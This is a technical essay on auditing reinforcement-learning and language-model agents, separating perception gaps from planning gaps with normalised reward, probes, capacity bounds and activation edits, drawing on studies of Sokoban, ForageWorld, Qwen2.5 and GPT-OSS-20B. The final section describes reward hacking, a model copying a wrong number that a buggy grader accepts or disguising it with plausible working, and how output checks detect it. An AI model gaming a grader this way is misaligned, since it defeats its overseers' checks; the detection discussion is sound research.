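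An agent's goals could therefore lie in how its weights make it respond to each situation, without any activation that stands for "the current goal". But the extra training may have created these responses rather than revealed ones the agent already had. The failed edits also tested only the directions that linear probes found, so the agent could still represent its goals in some other form.

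## Combining reward, probe and intervention in one audit

The tests for a missing state and for an unused one have to run in order. The tester needs to know that the network could have held the state before concluding much from a probe that does no better than guessing, and needs a probe to find the state before concluding much from an edit that changes no action. Allchin combines reward, a probe and the capacity bound into one verdict per task, and adds interventions for a few agents. The procedure below extends that design with controls from other studies.

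1. Compare random play with the best possible play, and discard the task if they are close. In one of Allchin's tasks the sequence must contain 0010. Random play is already optimal there, so a high reward is no evidence of learning.
2. Measure the agent's reward as a share of the optimum, on episodes of the training length and on longer ones. Report the score for random play beside it.
3. Train a fresh copy of the network to predict the state directly. If it fails, try more data before blaming the architecture.
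4. Freeze the agent and probe it on its own play and on random play, with a linear probe and a small non-linear one. For comparison, fit the same probes to the last few symbols and to an untrained network.
5. If the state is decodable, edit it and check whether the agent's actions change as the rules of the task predict. Include random edits of the same size and a case where the edit ought to work.
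6. Give a verdict for each training run, then one for the group, and state the thresholds.

Steps 1 and 3 don't need a trained agent, so a developer can do both before spending anything on reinforcement learning.

In an independent study, *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) also probed before editing, but on a richer task. Their agent plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. For each square of the board, linear probes predicted whether the agent would later push a box off it, and in which direction. The probes did far better when given the agent's activations than when given the raw board. Bush and colleagues then made 200 levels, each with a short and a long solution (25 designs, each rotated and reflected into eight versions), and added the probes' directions to the activations to steer the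 agent towards pushing a box along the longer route.

In the last of the agent's three layers, this worked 80.6% of the time, compared with 4.1% for random directions of similar size. The gap was smaller in the first layer, at 56.2% compared with 31.5%. The success rate for random directions also varied widely between sets, so a tester who tried just one set could easily misjudge the effect of an edit.

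### From results to verdicts

The numbers in the table are oracle-normalised reward, with random play in brackets, and the probe gap.

| Result | Example | Verdict it permits | Next test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random play is close to optimal | Sequence must contain 0010 | None | Choose a task that random play fails |
| The supervised network fails too | Parity on long episodes, with a network that sees only eight symbols | No evidence that reward training is at fault | More supervised data, then another architecture |
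| Poor reward, state not decodable | Parity with A2C: 0.66 (0.67), probe gap 0.01 | Perception gap | A stronger algorithm |
| Poor reward, state not decodable | Barcode checksum with PPO: 0.18 (0.18), probe gap 0.03 | Perception gap | More informative observations or direct supervision |
| Poor reward, state decodable | Sequence must end with 1000: 0.41 (0.20), probe gap 0.62 | Planning gap, with use of the state unknown | Edit the state, then refit a controller |
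| Good reward, state decodable | Remainders of 3 with PPO: 0.94 (0.48), probe gap 0.36 | Solved under the tested conditions | Edit the state, and repeat on longer episodes |
| Good reward, state not decodable | Two random automata | Perception gap, with the basis for the good reward unknown | Look for a shortcut, another variable or a code the probes cannot read |

Parity and the barcode checksum get the same verdict but need different follow-ups. The parity agent trained with A2C, a weak algorithm, so a stronger one such as PPO is worth trying, but the barcode agent had already trained with PPO. More training is also worth trying. On the modulo-3 counter, five times as much training raised A2C's reward from 0.51 to 0.95 and its probe gap from 0.02 to 0.34.

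The agent that must end with 1000 could play perfectly by following the number of steps left. A tester should therefore edit the agent's representations of both the steps left and the state.

A task counts as solved only under the conditions tested. In Allchin's comparison of algorithms on the modulo-3 counter, PPO agents averaged only 0.75 of the optimum on episodes of 65 to 128 symbols.

A tester learns least about the network when reward is good but no state can be decoded. This result was rare. Only 2 of the 106 random automata with a perception gap reached 0.85 of the optimum, and the median was 0.48.

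Research on language models gives another reason for caution. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) studied function vectors, which are directions in a model's activations that make it carry out a particular task, and found that they can steer the output where read-outs fail. According to *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026), this happened in 5 of 72 combinations of task and model, even with three kinds of read-out. The read-outs tested for the answer, however, which a vector that specifies the task need not contain. In some of the five cases, the read-outs may therefore have tested for the wrong variable.

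The fixed-observation comparison can help with an agent in this position. If the agent reliably picks the right action for each state after identical recent symbols, its network must hold information that the probes could not read. Otherwise, the agent is probably relying on recent symbols.

### How thresholds and training runs affect the verdict

Raising Allchin's threshold for good reward from 0.80 to 0.90 doesn't change the perception gaps, but it relabels 16 of the 47 automata with a decodable state from solved to planning gaps. The number solved falls from 32 to 16, and the number of planning gaps rises from 15 to 31. The label of those 16 automata therefore depends mostly on the tester's choice of threshold.

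The probe threshold can matter even more, and the preprint uses two. On the 15 main tasks, a probe gap below 0.15 counts as at or near chance. On the random automata, the threshold is a recovery of 0.5. Agents on the modulo-5 counter had a probe gap of 0.24, a recovery of 0.48 and a reward of 0.72 of the optimum. They would have a planning gap by the first threshold and a perception gap by the second, so an audit should always report the numbers next to the label.

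Normalised reward can also make an agent look better than it is. For example, a parity agent that scores 0.80 has made only 40% of the possible improvement over random play.

The number of training runs an audit needs depends on whether it judges one finished agent or a training method. Judging one agent requires many test episodes but no further training runs. A claim about a training method needs many runs, because some may learn the state while others fail to. If all five runs show a perception gap, the true share of runs that would show one could still be as low as 55%, at 95% confidence. That lower bound is 37% for three out of three runs and 86% for twenty out of twenty.

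Error bars from a handful of runs are unreliable too. Jordan, White and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, collected about 334,000 runs for each pairing of eight algorithms with fourteen benchmark tasks, then drew small samples from these runs and checked how often a 95% confidence interval missed the true value. Bootstrap intervals, which come from resampling the observed runs, became reliable only with between 10 and 100 runs per pairing, depending on how the tasks were weighted. Allchin reports intervals of this kind for several five-run experiments. Jordan and colleagues compared averages over many tasks, so their numbers don't apply exactly to a verdict on one task, but they are a good reason to distrust narrow intervals from three or five runs.

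### Choosing a repair

In the modulo-5 counting task, a supervised network tracks the remainder perfectly, but agents trained on reward alone recover less than half of it on average. This gap suggests trying to fix the agents by changing what their network observes or what it learns to predict.

Allchin tried the channel that occasionally reveals the true state and, for comparison, a hold action, which is an extra symbol that leaves the counter unchanged. The hold action makes the task easier to control without revealing anything about the state. Allchin also added a prediction loss, which trained the network to predict the channel's next symbol before seeing it. The ± figures are standard deviations across runs.

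| Change | Runs | Reward | Probe gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 0.50 ± 0.22 | 0.17 ± 0.16 |
| Hold action | 3 | 0.89 ± 0.09 | 0.27 ± 0.04 |
| Channel of pure noise, with prediction loss | 3 | 0.50 ± 0.24 | 0.14 ± 0.16 |
| Informative channel | 5 | 0.90 ± 0.07 | 0.38 ± 0.02 |
| Informative channel, with prediction loss | 5 | 0.93 ± 0.04 | 0.47 ± 0.02 |

Predicting pure noise didn't help, so the prediction loss is useful only when the channel carries information. With an informative channel, the loss made little difference to reward on episodes of the training length. But it raised the probe gap to 0.47, about the same as for agents trained directly on the true state. It also raised reward on episodes of 65 to 128 symbols from 0.61 to 0.80. A developer who stopped at the reward of 0.90 would have had agents that did much worse on long episodes, though the probe gap of 0.38 was a sign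 that there was still something to fix.

The prediction loss doesn't require labels for the true state, but it does require a channel. In office software, the channel might be a status page that the agent sees occasionally.

The hold action probably helped, but three runs per group are too few to establish this. The baseline runs varied so much that a rough 95% interval for the improvement from 0.50 to 0.89 extends from about −0.2 to 1.0. The effect of the prediction loss on the probe gap is much clearer, because each group had five runs with very similar results.

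A perception gap can sometimes be fixed without changing the observations or the training targets. When Allchin trained A2C for longer on the modulo-3 counter, better optimisation repaired both the representation and the reward. Allchin suggests that better representations can also help with planning gaps. This is plausible but has less support, because direct supervision on the true state raised reward by less than 0.20 on both tasks where the sequence must end with a set pattern.

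### Foraging agents without a known optimum

Most environments are too complicated for anyone to compute the best possible reward. Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025), in *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, studied one such environment, ForageWorld, with methods from neuroscience and research on animal behaviour. ForageWorld is a survival game on a 96 × 96 grid, of which the agent sees a 9 × 11 window. The agent has to find cows and water, sleep, and avoid predators. Cows run out locally, so it must leave a patch of food and come back later. Each episode takes place in a new world and lasts up to 100,000 steps.

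The agents were GRUs trained with PPO. In the standard version they also learned to predict their own position relative to where they started.

Simmons-Edler and colleagues had no optimum to compare against, so they compared agents with one another. Agents without memory did much worse, so the task rewards memory. They also tracked how agents moved, ate, drank and made tools during training. Early on, the agents mostly stayed near their starting point, but after about 20,000 training updates they switched abruptly to longer trips. Trained agents explored a new world in widening loops, then moved fairly directly between food patches they had already found. Little of this behavior was visible in the reward curves.

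Simmons-Edler and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to 7,978 choices by five agents to find out how the agents chose which patch to revisit. The agents favoured patches they had visited recently and patches where they had seen more cows. They also tended slightly to avoid patches where they had met predators. The researchers interpret this as a memory-based strategy.

There are simpler explanations for part of the pattern. The regression has no term for distance, and a recently visited patch is often a nearby one. A choice also counted only if the agent ate, which favours patches with more cows even if the agent is wandering. The regression explained a modest part of the choices, with a pseudo-R² of 0.12, where 0 means no improvement over a constant guess.

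The internal results fit the audit better. Linear decoders could read the agent's position relative to its starting point from its memory, and they beat their baseline up to 50 to 100 steps into the past and future. Without the position-prediction loss, decoding fell to chance, and performance dropped in large worlds but not in small ones. In the audit's terms, this looks like a perception gap and its repair. The network could hold position, but a linear decoder could read it only when training included the position-prediction loss as well as reward.

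Simmons-Edler, Badman and Rajan (2026), in an article with the same title, call the decoding of future positions a strong indicator of planning and note that the agent had no training objective for planning. Their claim seems too strong. The agent did learn to predict its current position, and a decoder that can recover an agent's position and heading can predict much about where it will be 50 steps later. A better baseline would give the decoder the agent's true position and recent movements. The researchers also do not report editing the activations. The agent performed worse without the position loss, which suggests that the policy uses position, but the loss may also have changed other things in the network.

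### When part of the audit is impossible

The full audit needs a task state that the tester can label at every step, access to the network's activations, and an optimum that is feasible to compute. For small automata, the optimum takes little computation. In the barcode task, with 20 states, ten symbols and episodes of 128 steps, the backward calculation covers about 25,600 combinations of state, symbol and step. In ForageWorld, the agent's position alone has 9,216 possible values, and the calculation would have to combine each of them with every arrangement of cows and predators.

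If the optimum can't be computed, a tester can place the agent between a floor and a ceiling. *Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains* (Tao, Guo and colleagues, 2025) uses an agent without memory as the floor and an agent that observes more of the hidden state as the ceiling. In the game Battleship, for example, the floor agent sees only whether its last shot hit, while the ceiling agent sees a grid of all its past hits and misses. If the ceiling agent does much better than the floor agent, memory is worth having, and another agent's place between the two is a rough substitute for normalised reward. On this benchmark, with 30 runs per agent, all three memory-based methods tested landed between the floor and the ceiling.

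A memoryless agent that sees everything sometimes sets the ceiling too low. Tao and colleagues also tested simulated robots with either their positions or their velocities hidden. Recurrent agents with this partial view usually beat memoryless agents that saw everything, apparently because the type of network mattered more than the missing information. Network width and the number of environments running in parallel changed the scores too, so the tester has to hold both fixed. Even then, an agent that matches the ceiling may be well below the true optimum.

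A missing state label is a more serious problem, because both the probe and the capacity bound need it. Sometimes the tester can recover labels afterwards. Bush and colleagues labelled each square of the Sokoban board with what the agent went on to do there, using only a recording of the episode. Allchin reconstructed automata from process logs, but an audit that uses such an automaton tests for the state of a simplified process. Otherwise the tester has to guess which variables matter, and a failed probe is then evidence only that those variables are absent.

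Without access to activations, the tester can't distinguish a perception gap from a planning gap. Behaviour can still show that an agent remembers something, if the agent beats the best score possible with a short memory or acts differently on identical observations. A developer who controls the agent's inputs and training can also reveal the true state to the agent and see whether reward rises. A large rise suggests the agent was missing the state, but this is weak evidence without a probe, because the hold action raised reward almost as much without revealing anything.

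## Applying the method to language-model agents

Most of the agents discussed so far started reward training with random weights. A language-model agent starts with a network that has already learned to predict a large amount of text, so it may be able to keep a short count before it earns its first reward. A tester therefore has to compare the agent's probe readings with those from the same model before reward training.

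A language model that reasons in text before it acts can also store information in that text. It may write "the count is odd so far" and reread the sentence at the next step. A probe on activations from before that sentence could fail even though the agent is keeping track of the count's parity, and a probe on activations after it could succeed only because it detects the word "odd". Forbidding written reasoning makes the probe's results easier to interpret, but few developers would deploy an agent with that restriction.

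### Hidden automata in Qwen2.5

Allchin ported the hidden automata to Qwen2.5, a family of open-weight language models, and did not allow written reasoning. Each step of an episode becomes a short message from a software tool. The prompt leaves out the rule, and arbitrary words replace the symbols so that the model cannot recognise a familiar puzzle. The model answers with a single token, and the probe reads the activations at the position where the model picks that token.

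The 3-billion-parameter model represented part of the state before any reward training. With eight-symbol episodes, the probe's balanced accuracy was 0.61 on the modulo-5 counter (chance is 0.20) and 0.75 on parity (chance is 0.50). With 24-symbol episodes, the counter probe's margin over chance fell from 0.41 to 0.09, and the margin in the 7-billion-parameter model was 0.14.

Some of that decline may come from the probe. There are only about 500 sequences of up to eight binary symbols, so the same sequence can appear in both training and test episodes, and a probe can do fairly well by memorising sequences. This is much harder with sequences of up to 24 symbols, because there are over 30 million of them. Allchin's selectivity checks partly guard against memorisation, but a cleaner test would evaluate the probe only on sequences that were not in its training set.

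Larger models did no better on the longer episodes. Allchin trained a small add-on to each model, called a LoRA adapter, to predict the true state directly. The table shows what share of the possible improvement over guessing the adapted models achieved. Each figure comes from one training run.

| Remainders of | 1.5 billion weights, 8 symbols | 14 billion, 8 symbols | 1.5 billion, 24 symbols | 14 billion, 24 symbols |
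|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| 7 | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.13 | 0.17 |

The small recurrent agents scored 1.00 on this kind of test. In the language-model agents, direct supervision recovers only part of the state, so if a probe scores low after reward training, we can't conclude that reward training was the cause.

Reward training on the eight-symbol counter for remainders of 5 shows why it matters to probe the frozen model as well. Allchin ran PPO three times for 300 iterations each, and reward never trended upwards. Two runs ended at 0.53 of the optimum, close to where they began, and the third ended at 0.27, below random play. After training, the probe beat guessing by 0.30 to 0.43, about the same as before. A tester who probed only the trained agents might have credited reward training with a representation that was already there.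 The algorithm itself worked, since it raised reward on the authenticate, fetch and submit routine.

### Reward that rose and collapsed

PPO had more effect on the modulo-7 counter, in a version where the model picks 80% of the symbols. In all six runs, reward stayed for a while between 0.47 and 0.68 of the optimum, less than a policy that remembers one symbol can earn. Five runs then peaked between 0.95 and 1.05, but four of these later collapsed to 0.13, below the 0.18 that random play earns, and the other fell back to its earlier level.

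Allchin saved checkpoints during three of the runs and probed some of them. The first run in the table is the one that never reached a peak, although its reward collapsed too.

| Model | Reward | Probe's balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Before reward training | 0.21 | 0.87 |
| First run, before its collapse | 0.66 | 0.38 |
| First run, after its collapse | 0.06 | 0.78 |
| Third run, near its peak | 0.96 | 1.00 |
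| Third run, 15 iterations later | 0.86 | 0.46 |

The collapsed model, with a reward of 0.06, appears to have a clear planning gap because the probe could still read the remainder. The original model already had such a gap before reward training, when the probe scored even higher, at 0.87, and the model played little better than at random. The readable remainder in the collapsed model is therefore not evidence that reward training ever taught the model to represent it. In the first run, the remainder was also least readable at whichever of the three measurements had the highest reward.

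No model earned good reward while its probe accuracy was at chance. Allchin suggests that this is because a pretrained model already holds part of the state on episodes short enough for it to learn from reward, and training did not erase it. The result depends on using chance as the standard. Two of the saved models earned 0.86 and 0.87 of the optimum with probe accuracies of 0.46 and 0.48. Those accuracies are less than 40% of the possible improvement over guessing, so the state would count as missing from both models under the 50% threshold that Allchin used for the random automata. Both models earned less than the 0.96 available to a policy that remembers four symbols, so they may have relied on recent symbols.

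Allchin calls the port a feasibility check and keeps it out of the preprint's main claims. That seems right, because the port covered only a few runs on one family of models. The port does show that the audit can run on a language model.

### A probe that fails when the mechanism changes

A probe that is accurate on a frozen model may not stay accurate when the environment changes. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Retention in Interactive Agents*, tested whether probes can decode an environment's mechanism from the activations of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The mechanism is which action affects which variable, under what conditions and after what delay. They fitted the probes on 12 families of procedures and applied the same probes, unchanged, to six other families. The table gives balanced accuracy at the last layer.

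| Probe | Original mechanisms | Renamed actions and states | Changed delays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.958 | 0.847 | 0.583 |
| Non-linear | 0.944 | 0.875 | 0.250 |

Renaming things did fairly little damage, but changing the delay between an action and its effect did a lot. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the model's activations contain information about the mechanisms, but that this information does not enable the model to handle the changed delays.

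Alternatively, the model may represent a new delay in a form the probes never learned to decode, because they were trained only on the original mechanisms. The non-linear probe's much larger drop fits this explanation, since a more flexible probe can learn more regularities that hold only in its training examples. Fitting a new probe on changed delays would help settle the question. Under either explanation, a developer who uses a probe to monitor a deployed agent needs to test it again whenever the workflow changes.

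Their remedy is to keep the mechanism in an explicit memory outside the network, which a tester can read directly. The memory records an effect only when trials with and without the action differ. That rule alone recovered every changed delay, but it also accepted 94.4% of the variables that merely mirror the real effect, as a warning light mirrors a fault. Adding a filter cut this to 5.6% and kept every delay correct.

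### A wrong map or a wrong move

A planning gap doesn't show whether an agent chose badly or chose sensibly based on an inaccurate representation of its situation. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to distinguish these two cases in GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI. The model moves through a grid one step at a time and should reach a goal in as few steps as possible.

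The prompt shows the whole grid at every step, so the model only has to turn rows of characters into a usable map, not track a hidden task state like parity. The researchers had also tried hiding distant squares, but the model then backtracked needlessly and walked into walls. GPT-5.1-Thinking, a stronger model, also backtracked needlessly.

They first compared each move with the shortest paths. On 7 × 7 grids, 97.3% of moves were optimal, compared with 78.7% on 15 × 15 grids. The share was 100% on grids without obstacles and 66.6% in the densest mazes. Rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference, but including a useless key did. The model picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves on those grids went towards it. This looks more like a misplaced preference than a misread map, though behaviour alone can't establish that.

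The researchers then decoded a map from the activations just before the model starts to reason. Their probe took those activations and the coordinates of one square, and predicted whether the square held the agent, the goal, a wall or open floor. A non-linear probe was right about 70% of the time, while linear probes never exceeded about 39%. The decoded maps were blurry. Arghal and colleagues report on the study's conference poster that only 12% to 21% of the squares labelled "agent" held the agent, because the probe gave nearby squares the same label. To get a single map, they took the most probable square for the agent and for the goal.

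Each move then has two scores, one against the shortest paths on the true grid and one against those on the decoded map. Suppose the goal is up and to the left, but the decoded map puts it up and to the right. Moving right is a mistake on the true grid but sensible on the decoded map, which suggests the agent has a wrong belief. Moving down is wrong on both, which suggests the agent chose badly.

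On average, 57.9% of the moves that were suboptimal on the true grid were optimal on the decoded map. The share ranged from 37.4% in the densest mazes to 88.4% on grids with few obstacles. Arghal and colleagues infer that a substantial fraction of the failures come from an inaccurate internal map rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

### What the decoded map leaves unproved

The 57.9% should be compared with a chance baseline. In an open grid with the goal on a diagonal, two of the four moves are optimal, so about half of all bad moves would be optimal by chance on a map with the goal in a random place. The figure also gives every grid size equal weight. Weighting each size by its error rate raises it to about 63%, while doing the same by obstacle density gives about 51%.

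A bigger problem is that the true grid predicts the agent's moves better than the decoded map does. Averaged over grid sizes, about 87% of moves were optimal on the true grid and 82.5% on the decoded map. The study's figures also let us isolate the moves that fit only one of the two:

| Grid size | Optimal only on the true grid | Optimal only on the decoded map |
|---|---|---|
| 7 × 7 | 8.6% of moves | 1.3% of moves |
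| 15 × 15 | 13.1% of moves | 12.8% of moves |

On small grids, these moves overwhelmingly fitted the true map, whereas most should have fitted the decoded map if the agent were acting on it. The probe is therefore often wrong about what the agent acts on, and some of the apparent false beliefs are probably the probe's errors.

Arghal and colleagues suggest that reducing the agent's belief to one square discards its uncertainty. When they allowed several candidate squares for the agent and the goal, the decoded maps explained more moves than the true grid did. Their suggestion could be right, but extra candidates make more moves count as optimal whatever the agent believes. A fair comparison would give the true grid the same number of nearby alternative squares.

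Their interventions don't settle whether the agent uses the decoded map either. They copied activations from runs in which the agent or the goal was in a different position. Copying a single layer changed the model's action in 0 of 456 cases, while copying all layers at once always changed it. Replacing every layer's activations over the text of the grid is close to showing the model a different grid, so it was bound to change the action. The single-layer result is also weak evidence that the map is unused, because the other layers still carry the original grid. Nobody has yet shown that editing only the decoded map changes where this agent goes.

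### Reasoning makes the state harder to read

Decoding accuracy for the map also fell from 75% to 60% after the model had reasoned, while accuracy for the next move rose from 41.5% to 66.5%. A tester who probed only at the moment of action would therefore underestimate how much information about the grid the agent had encoded.

In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, some of the same researchers (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied 3,194 decisions by GPT-OSS-20B on a single 9 × 9 grid, where the agent has to fetch a key and open a door. Before the model reasoned, a probe identified the agent's exact square in 34.8% of cases and came within one step in 95.5%. After the model reasoned, these figures fell to 13.1% and 60.8%.

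They also replaced the simple comparison of right and wrong moves with a score. Let $q(s)$ be the probability that the probes assign to state $s$, and let $g(s,a)$ be how much the agent values the state that action $a$ leads to. The belief-action gap of the chosen action $a$ is

$$R = \max_{a'} \sum_s q(s)\,g(s,a') - \sum_s q(s)\,g(s,a)$$

For example, suppose the belief assigns 70% probability to a square where going up is worth 1 and going right is worth 0, and 30% to a square where the values are reversed. Going up is worth 0.7 on average and going right 0.3, so an agent that goes right has a gap of 0.4, even if right is the correct move. The score treats the agent's uncertainty separately. Knowing its true square would be worth another 0.3, because the agent could then always earn 1.

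The average gap fell from 0.467 before reasoning to 0.268 after it, and from 0.514 to 0.288 on decisions where every probe was correct both times. Okcu and colleagues conclude that reasoning can bring actions into line with beliefs without making the beliefs more precise.

The least reliable part of the method is $g$. Nobody can observe what the agent values, so the researchers inferred it from the agent's moves. Before reasoning, the inferred values predicted only 29.2% of new moves, compared with 25% for guessing among four directions. After reasoning, they predicted 45.2%. Because the "before" and "after" scores use separately fitted values, part of the improvement may come from the change in the values used for scoring.

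The experiments on the reasoning text are easier to interpret. The researchers interrupted the reasoning at intermediate points and forced the model to name a move immediately. The probability of the move it eventually made rose from 0.35 early on to 0.92 in the final quarter, and in the median case its preferred move stopped changing about halfway through. When they inserted the beginning of the reasoning from a different decision, the forced move followed the inserted text. The activation edits they tried had a limited effect. To find out what drives an agent that reasons in writing, a tester should therefore edit the text as well as the activations.

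### The gap between knowing and doing

Language-model researchers call something like a planning gap the "knowing-doing gap". The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes it as the case where a model can write out a correct solution, even the right algorithm, but fails to carry it out. "Knowing" here means producing the right text. A probe tests whether a state can be decoded from the model's activations, which may be possible even when the model can't report that state.

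In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) studied this gap and two other failures: settling too early on an option that looks good, and favouring actions that occur often. Their tests included noughts and crosses and bandit problems, in which an agent repeatedly chooses among options with unknown payouts. Further reinforcement learning on the model's own written reasoning increased exploration and narrowed the gap.

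*PaperGuide* (2026) reports a later test of this kind, in which the model has to work out a score for each of three options and choose the one with the highest score. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct reasoned correctly on only 13.7% of steps, and on those steps it chose the right option 41.6% of the time, compared with 33% for random choice. For PaperGuide-7B, the paper's own model, the figures were 16.5% and 50.3%. Incorrect reasoning was therefore the main problem, and the knowing-doing gap added to it.

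The most extensive comparison, *Reading Right, Acting Wrong* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2026), uses systems' answers rather than their activations. It tested 17 fast systems that pick an action from a list, along with GPT-6.1 Sol, a reasoning model from OpenAI. In each of 19,663 situations, the researchers asked for the next action and, separately, for facts such as whether the last action had worked and what the agent was carrying. For the six most accurate systems, 73% to 85% of wrong actions came in situations where the system had answered every factual question correctly.

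These systems read most situations correctly, so most of their errors will occur in those situations even if misreading makes errors more likely. GPT-6.1 answered all the factual questions correctly in 94.3% of situations, but only 85.2% of its errors came from them. It chose wrongly in 10.5% of the situations it had read correctly and in 29.9% of the others, which is nearly three times the error rate.

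Correct answers also prove little if the questions leave out something the decision requires. Li and colleagues therefore propose a check that needs no model: group the situations that share the same correct answers, and see whether a single action is right throughout each group. If a group has no such action, the questions don't cover enough information to determine the right action, and a wrong action can't be blamed on the choice alone.

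They also generated situations that pass this check. Models that could read every fact, and could choose perfectly when given the facts, still lost 20 to 45 percentage points when they had to do both from the raw history. Accuracy rose to between 0.96 and 1.00 when a short program combined the models' own factual answers into an action. This is a behavioural version of fitting a new controller to frozen features, and it supports the same conclusion, that the system could supply the information but failed to combine it.

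On more realistic tasks, the facts helped much less. In ALFWorld, a simulated household, telling one system the next subgoal raised its accuracy by 16 points, while no set of facts added more than 5, so an agent can know where everything is and still fail to work out the next step.

### When reading the output is enough

For some failures, probes aren't worth the trouble. Suppose a model trains on arithmetic problems, and a bug in the grader also accepts a wrong number that appears in the prompt. The model may learn to copy that number. This is a form of reward hacking, in which a model earns reward without doing the intended task. A probe could detect the copying almost perfectly and still add almost nothing, because comparing the answer with the prompt also detects it, takes almost no computation, and doesn't require access to the network.

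Probes would be more useful against a disguised hack, such as one where the model writes plausible working but ends with the copied number. But reward training can reinforce only what a model already does some of the time, and a crude hack is usually easier to find by chance than an elaborate one. On this task, anyone can catch even the disguised hack by recomputing the sum.

The argument depends on having a quick, easy way to check the answer. In a long workflow, the outcome may not be known for days, or an agent that lost track halfway may still reach the correct result by luck. Output checks also don't explain the failures they detect. It makes sense to start with output checks and factual questions, and to use probes when those leave two possible explanations that would need different fixes.
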